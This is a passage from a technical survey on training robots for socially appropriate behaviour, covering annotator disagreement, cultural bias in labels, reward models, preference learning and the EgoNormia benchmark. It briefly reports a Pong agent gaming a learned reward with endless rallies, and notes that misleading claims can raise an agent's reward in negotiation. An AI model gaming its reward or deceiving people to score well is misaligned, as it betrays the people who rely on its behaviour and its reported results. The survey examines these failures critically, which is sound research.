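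The explanations give *GRACE* an advantage that a robot would not normally have, because annotators wrote them to justify the ratings that the system had to predict. An annotator who writes that the robot is too close has more or less revealed a low score. The first step, telling agreed scenes from contested ones, hardly worked. Doğan and colleagues asked people to guess whether others would agree about a scene, and the guesses had a balanced accuracy of 0.50 (chance) on MANNERS-DB and 0.45 on MannersDB+. The best classifiers reached 0.64 and 0.56. Poor labels may explain part of this, as MannersDB+ has only three ratings per scene, too few to measure disagreement well. Even so, a robot that asks for guidance only when it expects disagreement will often fail to ask when it should.

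A robot might instead use a profile of the person. For *RobotEQ 3.0*, Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people a 78-item questionnaire on personality, trust in robots, empathy and similar traits, and kept the ten whose answers differed most. These ten chose their preferred actions in the same 1,800 scenarios, choosing from five options in each that were all meant to be socially reasonable. The researchers repeated 20 scenarios to check each participant's consistency, and gave more weight to those who answered consistently. All 18 VLMs tested scored higher with a profile than without one. Qwen3.5-27B's score, for example, rose from 64.1 to 73.9 out of 100.

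These gains are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tried ten versions of each profile and reported whichever scored best for each participant and model. The scoring also favours models that select many actions, because half of the score depends only on whether at least one selected action matches. Participants selected 2.24 of the five actions on average, and a model that always selected all five would score at least 77 under the published formula. None of the 18 models scored that high, even with its best profiles. For one participant, a small Qwen model gained between 17 and 20 points whichever trait its profile described, which suggests that having a profile changed its answers more than the profile's content did. Giving the model somebody else's profile would be a good test of this.

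Participants with similar traits did not reliably make similar choices. Pairs with similar trust in robots tended to choose alike, but pairs with similar extraversion tended to differ. With only ten participants, either pattern could be due to chance. For now, a person's past judgements seem to be a better basis than their personality for predicting their choices.

### What happens when contested cases are thrown away

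A simpler response is to exclude the items annotators disagree on. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes this common practice in language research, in which developers take low agreement as a sign that an item is too hard. This makes sense if every item has one correct answer that some annotators missed. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns against assuming this, because people may also disagree when the guidelines are vague or their preferences differ.

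Imagine 100 situations. In 60 of them, nine people in ten share the same view, and in the other 40 the population is evenly split. Three annotators judge each situation, and the developers keep only the situations with unanimous judgements. The annotators will all agree on about 44 of the first group and, by chance, about 10 of the second. The annotators agree on all 54 situations that remain, and the share of evenly split situations has fallen from 40 per cent to 19 per cent, but a new person would still disagree with about 18 per cent of the labels.

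Fang and colleagues used a milder filter for *RobotEQ*, with experts deciding case by case whether to drop a contested action, but it can still remove contested cases. A model trained on the filtered data never sees the removed cases, so it cannot learn to be less certain about them. Filtering may also remove more examples of some norms than of others. In *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026), people chose which object a robot should fetch under various household norms. For the norm of serving with clean kitchen items, 58.6 per cent of answers included only the expected object and another 33.1 per cent included it along with others. Agreement was lower for some other norms, so a strict filter would remove more of their examples.

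Some disagreement is noise, and keeping careless answers doesn't improve a dataset. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) proposed a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to separate noise from meaningful disagreement. The model discards erratic labels but keeps consistent differences between groups. In tests on synthetic data, it recovered the true answers better than ordinary aggregation did. However, it can only find differences between groups that the developers thought to record. Instead of filtering, Xu and colleagues collected more responses, up to 28, for scenarios on which their pilot answers had conflicted.

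### Whose norms are in the data?

The people who gave these labels are a narrow group. *SocNav1* relied mostly on students in Spain, and *RobotEQ* entirely on students. *InterSocialBench* collected its answers in Chinese, and most participants in *RobotEQ 3.0* have a Chinese cultural background. The people in the scenes are much more varied. Students, rather than worshippers or fish farmers, labelled *RobotEQ*'s scenes of mosques and fish farms. *MANNERS-DB* puts children in the living room, but we can't learn from its labels what a child would mind.

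Robotics research in general has the same problem. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) reviewed 827 studies from the main conference on human-robot interaction between 2006 and 2022. It found that participants came mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that researchers often reported little about characteristics such as age, ethnicity, disability and expertise. The recent Chinese datasets widen the range of countries, but each is still drawn largely from a single country.

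Poor reporting makes the problem harder to see. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in language research, which has a longer tradition of annotation than robotics. For 90.4 per cent of tasks, researchers said how they had recruited annotators, but they mentioned language proficiency for only 24.0 per cent and training for 18.7 per cent. They also often left out annotators' social background.

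Some judgements differ by country. In *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (2025), Chinese and Belgian participants judged ways of touching that a language model had generated for one culture or the other, and the two groups differed significantly in what they found appropriate. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) describes an experiment in which people in the United States and China differed over how much a robot should do on its own initiative. But it also cites Marchesi and colleagues, who found that people's individual cultural values were a better predictor than nationality of whether they would include robots socially. One set of norms per country would therefore miss much of the variation.

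Recruiting a broader group of annotators doesn't help much if the developers then take a majority vote. Suppose 20 per cent of annotators come from a community that objects to an action everyone else accepts. With three annotators drawn at random, the objectors will form a majority only about 10 per cent of the time. Their norm will appear in the data as an occasional odd label, which a model will probably treat as an error. The dataset preserves the pool's diversity only if it keeps each person's answers and some way of linking them to one another. Developers can always calculate a consensus from these records later, but if they keep only the consensus, the individual answers are lost.

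### One room, several people

A robot has to do one thing at a time, even when the people around it want different things. In a living room after lunch, for example, a host, a friend, and a parent whose baby is asleep in the corner might rate the robot's options as follows.

| Action | Host | Friend | Parent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum up the crumbs | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.7 |
| Bring drinks | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |
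| Wait by the wall | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3.0 |

One position is that robots should follow a single shared standard. Guests can then predict what a robot will do even if they have never seen it before, and the robot doesn't need to keep a profile of anyone. A shared standard can also prevent a robot from acting on one person's prejudice, such as when a host wants it to ignore certain guests. In this room the robot would disregard the three adults' ratings and do what annotators had approved in similar scenes. It would probably leave the crumbs alone if those scenes included sleeping babies, but it might start vacuuming if they only showed people sitting around a table.

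Another position is that the robot should learn each person's own standard, as *StARS* does. This respects people's differences and works well when the robot serves one person. But even if the robot predicts all three sets of ratings perfectly, it still needs a rule for combining them. If it takes the average or obeys its owner, it will vacuum and wake the baby. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) treats a case like this, where one user prefers an option that another dislikes, as a conflict to resolve separately. Its method weighs the users' arguments as well as their preferences, so the parent's reason could count for more than a single low rating.

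One compromise is to rule out a shared set of actions and let personal preference decide among the rest. If a rating of 1 from anyone present rules an action out, the robot brings drinks, which everyone accepts but nobody loves. Malle and colleagues found that prohibitions were much less specific to particular places than prescriptions were, so a shared list of prohibitions is more likely to carry over to a new room. People also accept far more than they prefer, so ruling out unacceptable actions can still leave a lot of choice. For example, 12 respondents would have tolerated quiet companionship from the robot with the low battery.

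The difficulty is deciding how many objections should rule an action out. Even the action that GPT-5.6-sol's votes favoured was unacceptable to 11.7 per cent of respondents. If people objected independently at that rate, there would be a 46 per cent chance of at least one objection in a group of five and a 71 per cent chance in a group of ten. People who share a room probably agree more than this assumes, but giving everyone a veto would still often leave a robot at a party with no permitted action, perhaps not even waiting by the wall. A workable floor would need to depend on how many people object and how serious the harm is, and to count people who can't object. *RobotValues* (2026), a set of household scenarios, requires each scenario to list everyone the robot's decision materially affects, which here would include the baby.

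*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) lists three accounts from language model research of how an AI system should treat a variety of views: its answers can cover the range of reasonable views, follow whichever values someone selects, or reflect views in proportion to how common they are. A chatbot can present several views in one answer, but a robot must either vacuum a room or leave it. If it vacuumed on two occasions out of three to reflect a two-thirds majority, the parent would still object. The paper argues that such accounts neglect how a system handles disagreement between the people who hold the views, and that the disagreement should stay visible. In the living room, the robot could bring the drinks and tell the host that it has left the crumbs because the baby is asleep, so that the host can disagree.

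## How does a judgement become a training signal?

Developers use appropriateness labels to change a robot's policy in several ways, which differ in how strongly they optimise the robot for whatever the labels favour. At one extreme, the robot copies actions that people approved. At the other, it makes thousands of attempts to find the actions that score highest according to a model of those people's opinions. Mistaken labels matter more when the optimisation is stronger.

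### Copying approved actions

Supervised imitation uses the labels as a filter. The developer keeps the set $D^{+}$ of scenes and actions that annotators approved and trains the policy to make those actions more likely. If $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in scene $s$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(s,a)\in D^{+}} \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

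Each term shrinks as the policy gives the approved action a higher probability. In the living room with the sleeping baby, suppose annotators approved both bringing drinks and waiting by the wall. The policy learns to do one or the other, roughly as often as each appears in the data. Vacuuming is not in the sum, so the policy does not learn how bad it would be. If annotators approved an action by mistake, the robot will copy it in similar scenes, but training will not push it towards more extreme versions.

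Discarding the rejected actions makes it harder to train a reward model later. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *Position* that robotics datasets built for imitation keep expert demonstrations and filter out failures. These datasets therefore contain few examples of bad behaviour for a reward model to learn from.

### Predicting the rating

Regression uses the rejected actions too. A model with parameters $\psi$ takes a scene and an action and outputs a score $r_\psi(s,a)$, and training brings the score close to the ratings $y_i$ that people gave:

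$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_\psi(s_i,a_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

If someone rated vacuuming 1 and the model predicts 3, that rating adds 4 to the sum of squared errors. A prediction of 2 would add 1. This step doesn't change the robot's behaviour. The simplest way to use the result is to score every action on a fixed list and choose the one with the highest score, which is how Ozbey and colleagues describe action selection in the work behind *StARS*.

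They also rescale the ratings before training, by subtracting each action's average and dividing by its spread. This helps with actions such as carrying drinks, whose ratings differ so little between scenes that a model can otherwise keep its error low by always predicting the usual rating. After rescaling, these small differences count as much as the large differences for vacuuming. The developer has to undo the rescaling before comparing one action with another.

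A regression score keeps the meaning of the original scale, so a developer can program the robot to do nothing when every option scores below 3. However, people use scales differently, as seen in *SocNav1*. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), participants who rated clips of robot movement could choose how many categories to use, with a minimum of two. A 1 can then mean "best" for one person and "nearly worst" for another, so only the order of each person's ratings is safe to use.

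### Learning from comparisons

Preference learning starts from the order. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each option a score and makes the probability of preferring $A$ to $B$ a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The chess rating system works in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. To see what a score difference means, suppose 80 per cent of people prefer that the robot wait rather than vacuum. Solving the formula for the difference gives

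$$r_A-r_B = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

An even split gives a difference of 0, and a 99 per cent preference gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi) = -\sum_{(A,B)} \left[\mu \log P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person chose $A$, 0 if they chose $B$, and one half if they called it a tie.

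The model assumes that all the options lie on a single scale, which is a strong assumption. If 80 per cent of people prefer waiting to vacuuming and 80 per cent prefer vacuuming to mopping, the score differences add up to 2.77, so the model predicts that 94 per cent prefer waiting to mopping. People's actual preferences may not match this prediction. An 80 per cent preference also gives the same difference of 1.39 whether everyone wavers between the two options or four people in five are sure of one and the fifth is sure of the other. Adding 10 to every score leaves every prediction unchanged, so the scores alone don't show which actions are acceptable and which are not.

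The modern use of this method in reinforcement learning dates from 2017, when Christiano and colleagues applied it to much harder problems than earlier work had. As training went on, they trained several reward models on different samples of the comparisons and asked people to compare the clips on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than choosing clips at random. They also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which limits how much one careless answer about an obvious pair can distort the scores. Under that assumption, an 80 per cent preference for one clip implies a score difference of 1.61.

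Policies trained on 700 human comparisons per task came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robot tasks, even though they never saw the true reward. On one task, people's answers worked better than artificial answers computed from the true reward, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer a robot that was standing upright. On these robot tasks, learning from comparisons also worked much better than learning from the exact total reward of each clip, probably because the totals varied so widely. This is weaker evidence about a five-point appropriateness scale, where ratings can't vary nearly as much. On the Atari games, where the researchers had limited the size of the rewards, neither method was consistently better.

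### Choosing among sampled actions

A learned score can steer a robot without any change to its policy. The policy proposes several actions and the robot carries out the one with the highest score. In *DiVeR* (2026), which applies this method to short sequences of robot movements, the rule is

$$a^{\star} = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\ldots,N\}} r_\psi\left(s, a^{(i)}\right), \qquad a^{(i)} \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)$$

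The $N$ candidates are independent samples from the policy. The robot can carry out only one of them, so the scorer must score them before the robot acts. It must either judge each planned action directly, as in *DiVeR*, or work from a prediction of what the cameras would see afterwards.

Choosing among $N$ samples can make an action at most $N$ times as likely as before, because an action can be selected only if the policy proposes it. If the policy proposes a bizarre action once in 1,000 samples, choosing among 16 samples raises its probability to at most 1.6 per cent, however highly the scorer rates it. For the same reason, selection can't make a robot wait by the wall reliably if its policy hardly ever proposes doing so.

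Within the limit, performance depends on the scorer. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports simulated manipulation tasks in which using a poorly trained scorer to choose among 16 candidates did worse than taking a single candidate without any selection. Liang and colleagues add that improvements may come from drawing more samples rather than from the scorer, so a fair test has to vary the number of samples and the scorer separately.

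### Training against the score

Reinforcement learning removes the limit, because the policy itself changes and can come to propose actions that it once almost never took. To restrain it, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the objective for language models. Written for a robot's scenes and actions, it is

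$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\; a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\left[r_\psi(s,a)\right] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right]$$

The first term is the average score of the actions that the current policy $\pi_\theta$ takes. The reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, often trained by supervised imitation. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when the current policy behaves exactly like the reference and grows quickly when the current policy favours actions that the reference rarely took. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

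The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for behaviour like the behaviour it has seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that it keeps the policy near the region where the reward model was trained. For any one scene, the best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^{\star}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{r_\psi(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

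Suppose the robot initially vacuums after lunch 90 per cent of the time and waits the other 10 per cent. The reward model has learned the 80 per cent preference for waiting, so it scores waiting 1.39 higher than vacuuming. The table shows how often the robot waits after ideal training with different values of $\beta$.

| Value of $\beta$ | How often the robot waits |
|---|---|
| Before training | 10% |
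| 1 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.25 | 97% |
| 0.1 | more than 99.9% |

With a heavy penalty for departing from its starting policy, the robot still vacuums most of the time, although most people would rather it waited. The penalty preserves the policy's bad behaviours as well as its good ones. With a light penalty, the robot waits practically every time, even though one person in five doesn't share that preference. If the reward model had the preference backwards, the robot would vacuum just as reliably.

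Robotics researchers also use this kind of penalty. *VLAW* (2026) derives its policy update from such an objective, but replaces the raw score with an estimate of how much better an action is than the reference policy's average. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also keeps a robot policy close to a frozen supervised model, but it swaps the two policies inside the divergence. The swapped version mainly penalises the policy for dropping behaviour the reference showed, while the version above mainly penalises it for adopting behaviour the reference avoided, which is usually the greater worry for a robot among people.

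Not everyone uses a penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several language model projects that did better with $\beta$ set to zero. Removing the penalty seems safer when a program can check the answer than when the score estimates people's opinions. Christiano and colleagues started from an untrained policy, so they had no reference worth staying close to. Instead, they kept collecting comparisons during training. When they collected them only at the beginning, one agent learned to play endless rallies of *Pong* without trying to score.

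### What a body adds

A robot's reward model has to infer what happened from video that may not show it, whereas a language model's reward model is given the same text the user reads. Liang and colleagues labelled 1,117 videos of robots doing manipulation tasks and found that more than a third of the camera views showed too little to judge the task fully. Hiding the decisive view made nearly all of the reward models less accurate, and none had a way to indicate that the video showed too little. In the living room, if the sofa blocked the camera's view of the baby, a reward model would score the vacuuming as if the baby weren't there.

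Behaviour also unfolds over time, while people tend to judge it as a whole. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by treating a clip's score as the sum of the scores of its moments:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t r_\psi(s^1_t,a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t r_\psi(s^1_t,a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t r_\psi(s^2_t,a^2_t)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two clips and $t$ runs over the moments in each. If a robot brushes past someone and then parks neatly, and people prefer another clip, their answer doesn't show which moment they disliked. The model has to infer it from many clips in which the two events occur separately. Clip length affects this problem, called credit assignment. The researchers got more information per comparison from longer clips but less per frame, and single frames worked much worse than clips. A plain sum also assumes that every second counts equally, which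 is doubtful for social behaviour, since one collision can outweigh a minute of courtesy. *SPLC* (2026), a method for robots moving through crowds, learns a weight for each moment as well as a score.

Real-world attempts are slow and may hurt someone. Christiano and colleagues described reinforcement learning systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A simulator can generate that much overnight, which is impossible in a real household. Developers therefore train in simulation, learn from recordings, or start with a policy that already works fairly well and allow it a small number of real attempts.

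### RoboReward and the scoring of progress

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the last approach and of current general-purpose reward models. It trains VLMs to score the outcome of a robot's task from 1 to 5, given a video of the robot and the instruction it received. A score of 1 means the final state shows no change relevant to the goal, 3 means good progress with major requirements unmet, and 5 means the final state meets every requirement. All the tasks are manipulation tasks with no social content.

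They chose this scale after a test in simulation. Policies trained with a learned five-point or continuous progress score improved almost as fast as policies trained with the true reward, while a learned yes-or-no score was clearly worse. This is a reason to collect graded appropriateness ratings rather than yes-or-no labels, although no one has shown that the result for progress also holds for appropriateness.

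Most of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations, nearly all of them successes. To get failures, Lee and colleagues kept the videos and changed the instructions. For example, a robot that puts a pepper in a pot has succeeded at that task, partly succeeded at putting the pepper on a shelf, and failed at cleaning the pot. Language models wrote the new instructions and scores, and a VLM rejected those that didn't fit. The researchers also cut successful videos short to create partial successes, and added real successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people score robots' attempts. This gave 45,072 scored examples for training. People checked every example in the separate test set of 2,831.

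The larger *RoboReward* model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest average error of 22 models on the test set, at 0.67 of a point. The general models in the comparison date from 2025, and one of them, GPT-5 mini, came close with 0.69. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for robotics, had an error of 0.91. Leaving the artificial failures out of training raised the smaller *RoboReward* model's error from 0.85 to 1.45. But it made almost no difference on the RoboArena videos (0.80 against 0.81), where the failures are real and people gave the scores. Much of the rest of the test set came from the same relabelling and cutting as the training data, so part of the overall gain may only reflect the model learning to recognise these artificial failures.

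Lee and colleagues then used the larger model to train a real robot arm on two tasks the model had not seen. The arm started from an imitation policy and practised each task for 6,000 steps, or roughly 90 full-length attempts. The table gives its success rate over 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
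| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward (8 billion parameters) | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The improvement over the starting policy is far too large to be luck. On the first task, training with *RoboReward* led to ten successes and training with human rewards led to fifteen, a difference that could be luck. More accurate reward models also produced better policies in the researchers' simulations, with a correlation of 0.83.

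In a later test by Liang and colleagues, the smaller *RoboReward* model was good at picking out the most successful videos, but it detected only about 4 per cent of the moments when a robot slipped backwards in its task, partly because its five-grade scale is too coarse to show most changes. The model could help a developer choose good recordings for training, but it would be little use for alerting a robot to a mistake during a task.

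Most embodied reward models, including *RoboReward*, score task progress rather than social appropriateness, so fetching water in a borrowed glass would earn a score of 5. A developer could add the norm to the instruction, but Liang and colleagues found that broken constraints were the hardest failures for reward models to detect as they happened. Dropping an object looks like a setback, but placing it neatly in the wrong spot looks like progress, as does fetching water in a borrowed glass.

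### Scores for social behaviour

A few reward models score social behaviour, mostly in navigation. In *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025) trained a model called SN26 by regression on people's ratings of whole robot journeys. Raters watched each journey from above, read what the robot was doing (looking for a fire extinguisher, say, or carrying dangerous lab samples), and moved a slider from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". On test journeys, the model's scores correlated at 0.80 with the ratings. The best of the usual handwritten measures, the greatest number of people within 40 centimetres of the robot at once, correlated at −0.42 (more people, lower ratings).

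SN26's predictions differed from individual ratings by an average of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a small set of journeys that many people had rated, they differed from the average rating by only 0.05. Much of the apparent error is therefore probably disagreement between raters. As with *RobotEQ*, selection accounts for part of the agreement. The researchers kept 22 of the 49 participants, dropping those who skipped control questions, contradicted themselves or strayed too far from the group's average.

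The score reflects both how politely the robot behaves and how well it completes its task. Removing the information about whether the robot reached its goal worsened the model's performance about as much as removing the information about intrusions into people's space. That suits a general measure of quality, but a policy trained on the score could offset some rudeness by reaching its goal. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest using the score for training but did not do so themselves.

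Other studies have gone on to train a policy. *SPLC* fits the Bradley-Terry model to preferences about movement through crowds and then applies reinforcement learning to recorded data. In *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) had annotators watch recordings from a robot's camera and answer five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the robot could turn left or was in immediate danger. They used a formula to turn the answers into a ranking of possible movements, then trained the reward model on the rankings with an extension of Bradley-Terry that treats each ranking as successive choices from the remaining options. The questions are about what is feasible and safe, so the reward has less to do with courtesy than its training on "human preferences" might suggest.

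### Labels from people and labels from language models

All these methods work the same way whoever supplies the labels, and language models increasingly supply them. *SOTOPIA-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used such labels in a complete social training process for agents that only exchange text. Pairs of language models played characters with private goals. GPT-4o then read each finished conversation and judged how much every utterance had contributed to the outcome. If an agent scored 9 out of 10 for achieving its goal and one remark's contribution was rated 0.5, that remark received 4.5. A weighted average combined this score with similar ones for maintaining the relationship and seeking knowledge. A reward model was trained by regression to predict that average from the conversation so far, and the agent was trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

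This is a good way to assign credit, because a model that has read the whole exchange can identify which remark changed the conversation's course. The trained agent scored 7.17 out of 10 for achieving its goals on the harder set of scenarios and 8.31 on the full set, better than earlier methods. But language models supplied the conversations, the labels and those final scores, so a judgement that the models share and people don't could go unnoticed at every stage. Yu and colleagues report that different families of language models largely agree about which remarks mattered, but the models could agree with each other and still differ from people. A high score also doesn't show that the agent behaved well, since, as Yu and colleagues note, a misleading claim can help an agent in a negotiation.

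Human comparisons can be inexpensive, which weakens the cost argument for machine labels. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage of the time. Social judgements would cost more, because judging a social scene takes longer than judging a hopping robot and a dataset meant to show disagreement needs several people per scene. But the largest saving from machine labels comes from leaving out that variety of opinion, which makes human labels worth having and which the language models in *InterSocialBench* failed to reproduce.

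Some developers remove human judgement almost entirely. *RoboMonkey* (2025) trains a scorer for robot actions on comparisons that a program makes by checking which of two movements is closer to a recorded one. That may be reasonable for grasping a cup, but a robot can match a recorded movement closely and still make it at the wrong moment. A common compromise is to have a language model write the labels and people check them, as Lee and colleagues did for their test set. Chen, Tan and Chen (2025) did the same in *EQA-RM* for a reward model that scores answers to questions about indoor scenes. Checking a label is easier than judging from scratch, but people may also be more lenient when they check, as the yes-or-no answers that Malle and colleagues collected suggest.

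## Can a benchmark of reasonable actions be used for training?

A multiple-choice benchmark comes with answers that people have already checked, so a developer might train on one instead of collecting new judgements. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is an obvious candidate, with 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person videos of everyday activities. Each question asks what the person wearing the camera should do next.

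For each question, a model picks the best of five actions, the last of which is always "none of the above". It then picks the best of five justifications. Finally, it selects every sensible action, not just the best one. In one video, a hiking companion's boot is stuck in the mud, and the options are roughly as follows.

| Option | Action | Norm it serves |
|---|---|---|
| A | Step into the mud and free the boot together | Cooperation |
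| B | Keep your distance and offer encouragement | Politeness and personal space |
| C | Go to dry ground and let the person hold on to you | Cooperation and coordination |
| D | Step back and take another route | Safety |
| E | None of the above | |

The answer is C, because it gives the companion stable support without the risk that both hikers get stuck. Each of the other actions follows a real norm. Stepping into the mud is helpful, and taking another route is safe. To answer correctly, a model must not only know each norm but also work out which ones matter most here.

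### How the questions are made

Rezaei and colleagues took 4,446 short samples from Ego4D, a collection of 3,650 hours of first-person video. GPT-4o described each scene and wrote the best action for it. It then changed the description in three ways and wrote the best action for each version. These actions serve as the wrong options, so each wrong option would be right in a different situation. In an example from the model's instructions, someone walking a dog beside a road should keep it on a leash. If the dog were a stray, the person should use a treat to lead it to a shelter, and if it were a guide dog, the person should let it lead.

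Automatic filters then removed impossible or harmful actions, along with questions whose answer was obvious without the video (blind filtering). Next, two annotators had to agree on the best action. If none of the options was right, they could write their own, and the researchers then reconciled the answers by hand or dropped the question. Rezaei and colleagues report that this stage halved the number of usable questions, and that a second round of expert checks kept 85 per cent of the rest. Overall, they rejected 58.3 per cent of the original samples, leaving 41.7 per cent. The two human stages alone would have left 42.5 per cent, so the automatic filters seem to have removed very few questions outright.

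The annotators were 90 people in the United States who had passed a screening test that two-thirds of applicants failed. They typically spent 76 seconds on a question. The reported 3,095 annotations average fewer than two per finished question, so some answers may reflect only one person's judgement despite the two-person rule.

### How well models do

The main score counts a question as correct only if the model picks both the right action and the right justification. The score for sensible actions measures the overlap between the set $M$ that the model selects and the set $H$ that annotators marked:

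$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M \cup H|}$$

If annotators marked A and C as sensible in the hiking example, a model that selects A, B and C scores 2/3, and one that selects only C scores 1/2. The table gives some of the published results from 2025, in per cent.

| | Best action and justification | Sensible actions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.4 | 85.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.9 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 39.8 | 59.6 |
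| GPT-4o without the video | 17.7 | 55.9 |
| Always the same option | 25.3 | 40.5 |

The first version of *EgoNormia* reported a best score of 45 per cent. In a later draft, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 53.7 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.2. In the published paper, Flash fell to 50.3 and Pro rose to 53.9, the best main score. Because scores changed this much between versions, differences of a few points between models mean little.

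The human score is high partly because the researchers removed questions on which people disagreed, as Fang and colleagues did for *RobotEQ*. A smaller set of 200 questions includes only those that five annotators all answered the same way, so the human score is necessarily 100 per cent. The best model scored 64.7 per cent on this set.

These models are now old, and no one appears to have published results on the full set for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest recent figure comes from *EgoGapBench* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested Gemini 3 Flash on 543 EgoNormia questions in which someone other than the camera wearer is doing something. The model picked the right action 66.9 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.4 per cent on the full set, but the difference doesn't show progress, because GPT-4o also scored much higher on the selected questions (56.7 per cent)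 than on the full set (45.1 per cent).

A newer test suggests that the difficulty remains. *AIRIS* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave 45 models multiple-choice questions about first-person videos, showing them only what had happened so far. The best model scored 68.8 per cent on questions about how to react. But no model reached 14.7 per cent when it had to be right about whether to step in, what kind of action to take and exactly what to do, all at once.

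Training on norms would help only if models fail because they misjudge norms, and not because they misread the video, which would call for better vision. Rezaei and colleagues examined models' written reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70 per cent of the errors to faulty reasoning about norms and less than 25 per cent to perception. This supports training on norms, although the written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, and newer models may make different mistakes.

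### Looking up similar cases

Rezaei and colleagues used their data to improve a model without changing its parameters. Their method, NormThinker, has the model describe a new scene, finds the five most similar cases in EgoNormia, and shows the model these cases and their answers before it responds. The table gives GPT-4o's results, in per cent, on questions that were not among the cases it could look up.

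| Cases shown | Best action and justification | Best action alone | Sensible actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8 | 44.9 | 59.6 |
| Random | 41.3 | 51.0 | 52.6 |
| Five most similar | 49.2 | 54.5 | 56.2 |

The main score rose by 9.4 points with similar cases and by only 1.5 with random ones, so the similarity of the cases seems to matter. But the score for choosing an action, which is what a robot needs to do, rose by 9.6 points with similar cases and by 6.1 with random ones. Much of that improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the annotators preferred. The score for sensible actions fell with both similar and random cases, possibly because seeing examples with one best answer made the model worse at recognising the other acceptable ones.

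The researchers also tried NormThinker on footage from a robot assistant, using 11 questions that they wrote to be hard. GPT-4o's score rose from one correct answer to five, while people got eight right. If similar cases made no difference, each answer that changed would be as likely to get worse as better. Even in the most favourable case, where four answers improved and none got worse, the probability of this happening by luck would be one in 16. The 95 per cent confidence interval for five out of 11 runs from about 17 to 77 per cent, so the test gives almost no idea of how often the method would succeed on other robot footage.

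Most of the improvement was also in the justifications, where correct answers rose from two to five, compared with five to seven for actions. A sample of 11 is enough to show that the method runs on robot video and is worth testing further, but not that a robot would behave better.

### Using the answer key as a reward

Reinforcement learning can use the data more directly, because an answer key can replace the reward model. The model being trained answers a question, and a program rewards it if the answer matches the key. Vinod, Pandit and colleagues (2025) used this method in *EgoVLM* to train a three-billion-parameter VLM on general questions about first-person videos, such as what someone is trying to achieve. The model received one point for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format.

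The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model answer the same question several times and compares the answers' rewards. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward and $G$ is the number of answers, which was six in this study. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model answers the hiking question six times in the correct format, choosing C twice, A twice and D twice. The answers with C earn 2 points and the rest earn 1, so the advantages are about +1.41 for C and −0.71 for both A and D. If all six answers were C, or all six were wrong, every reward would be the same and the model would learn nothing from the question.

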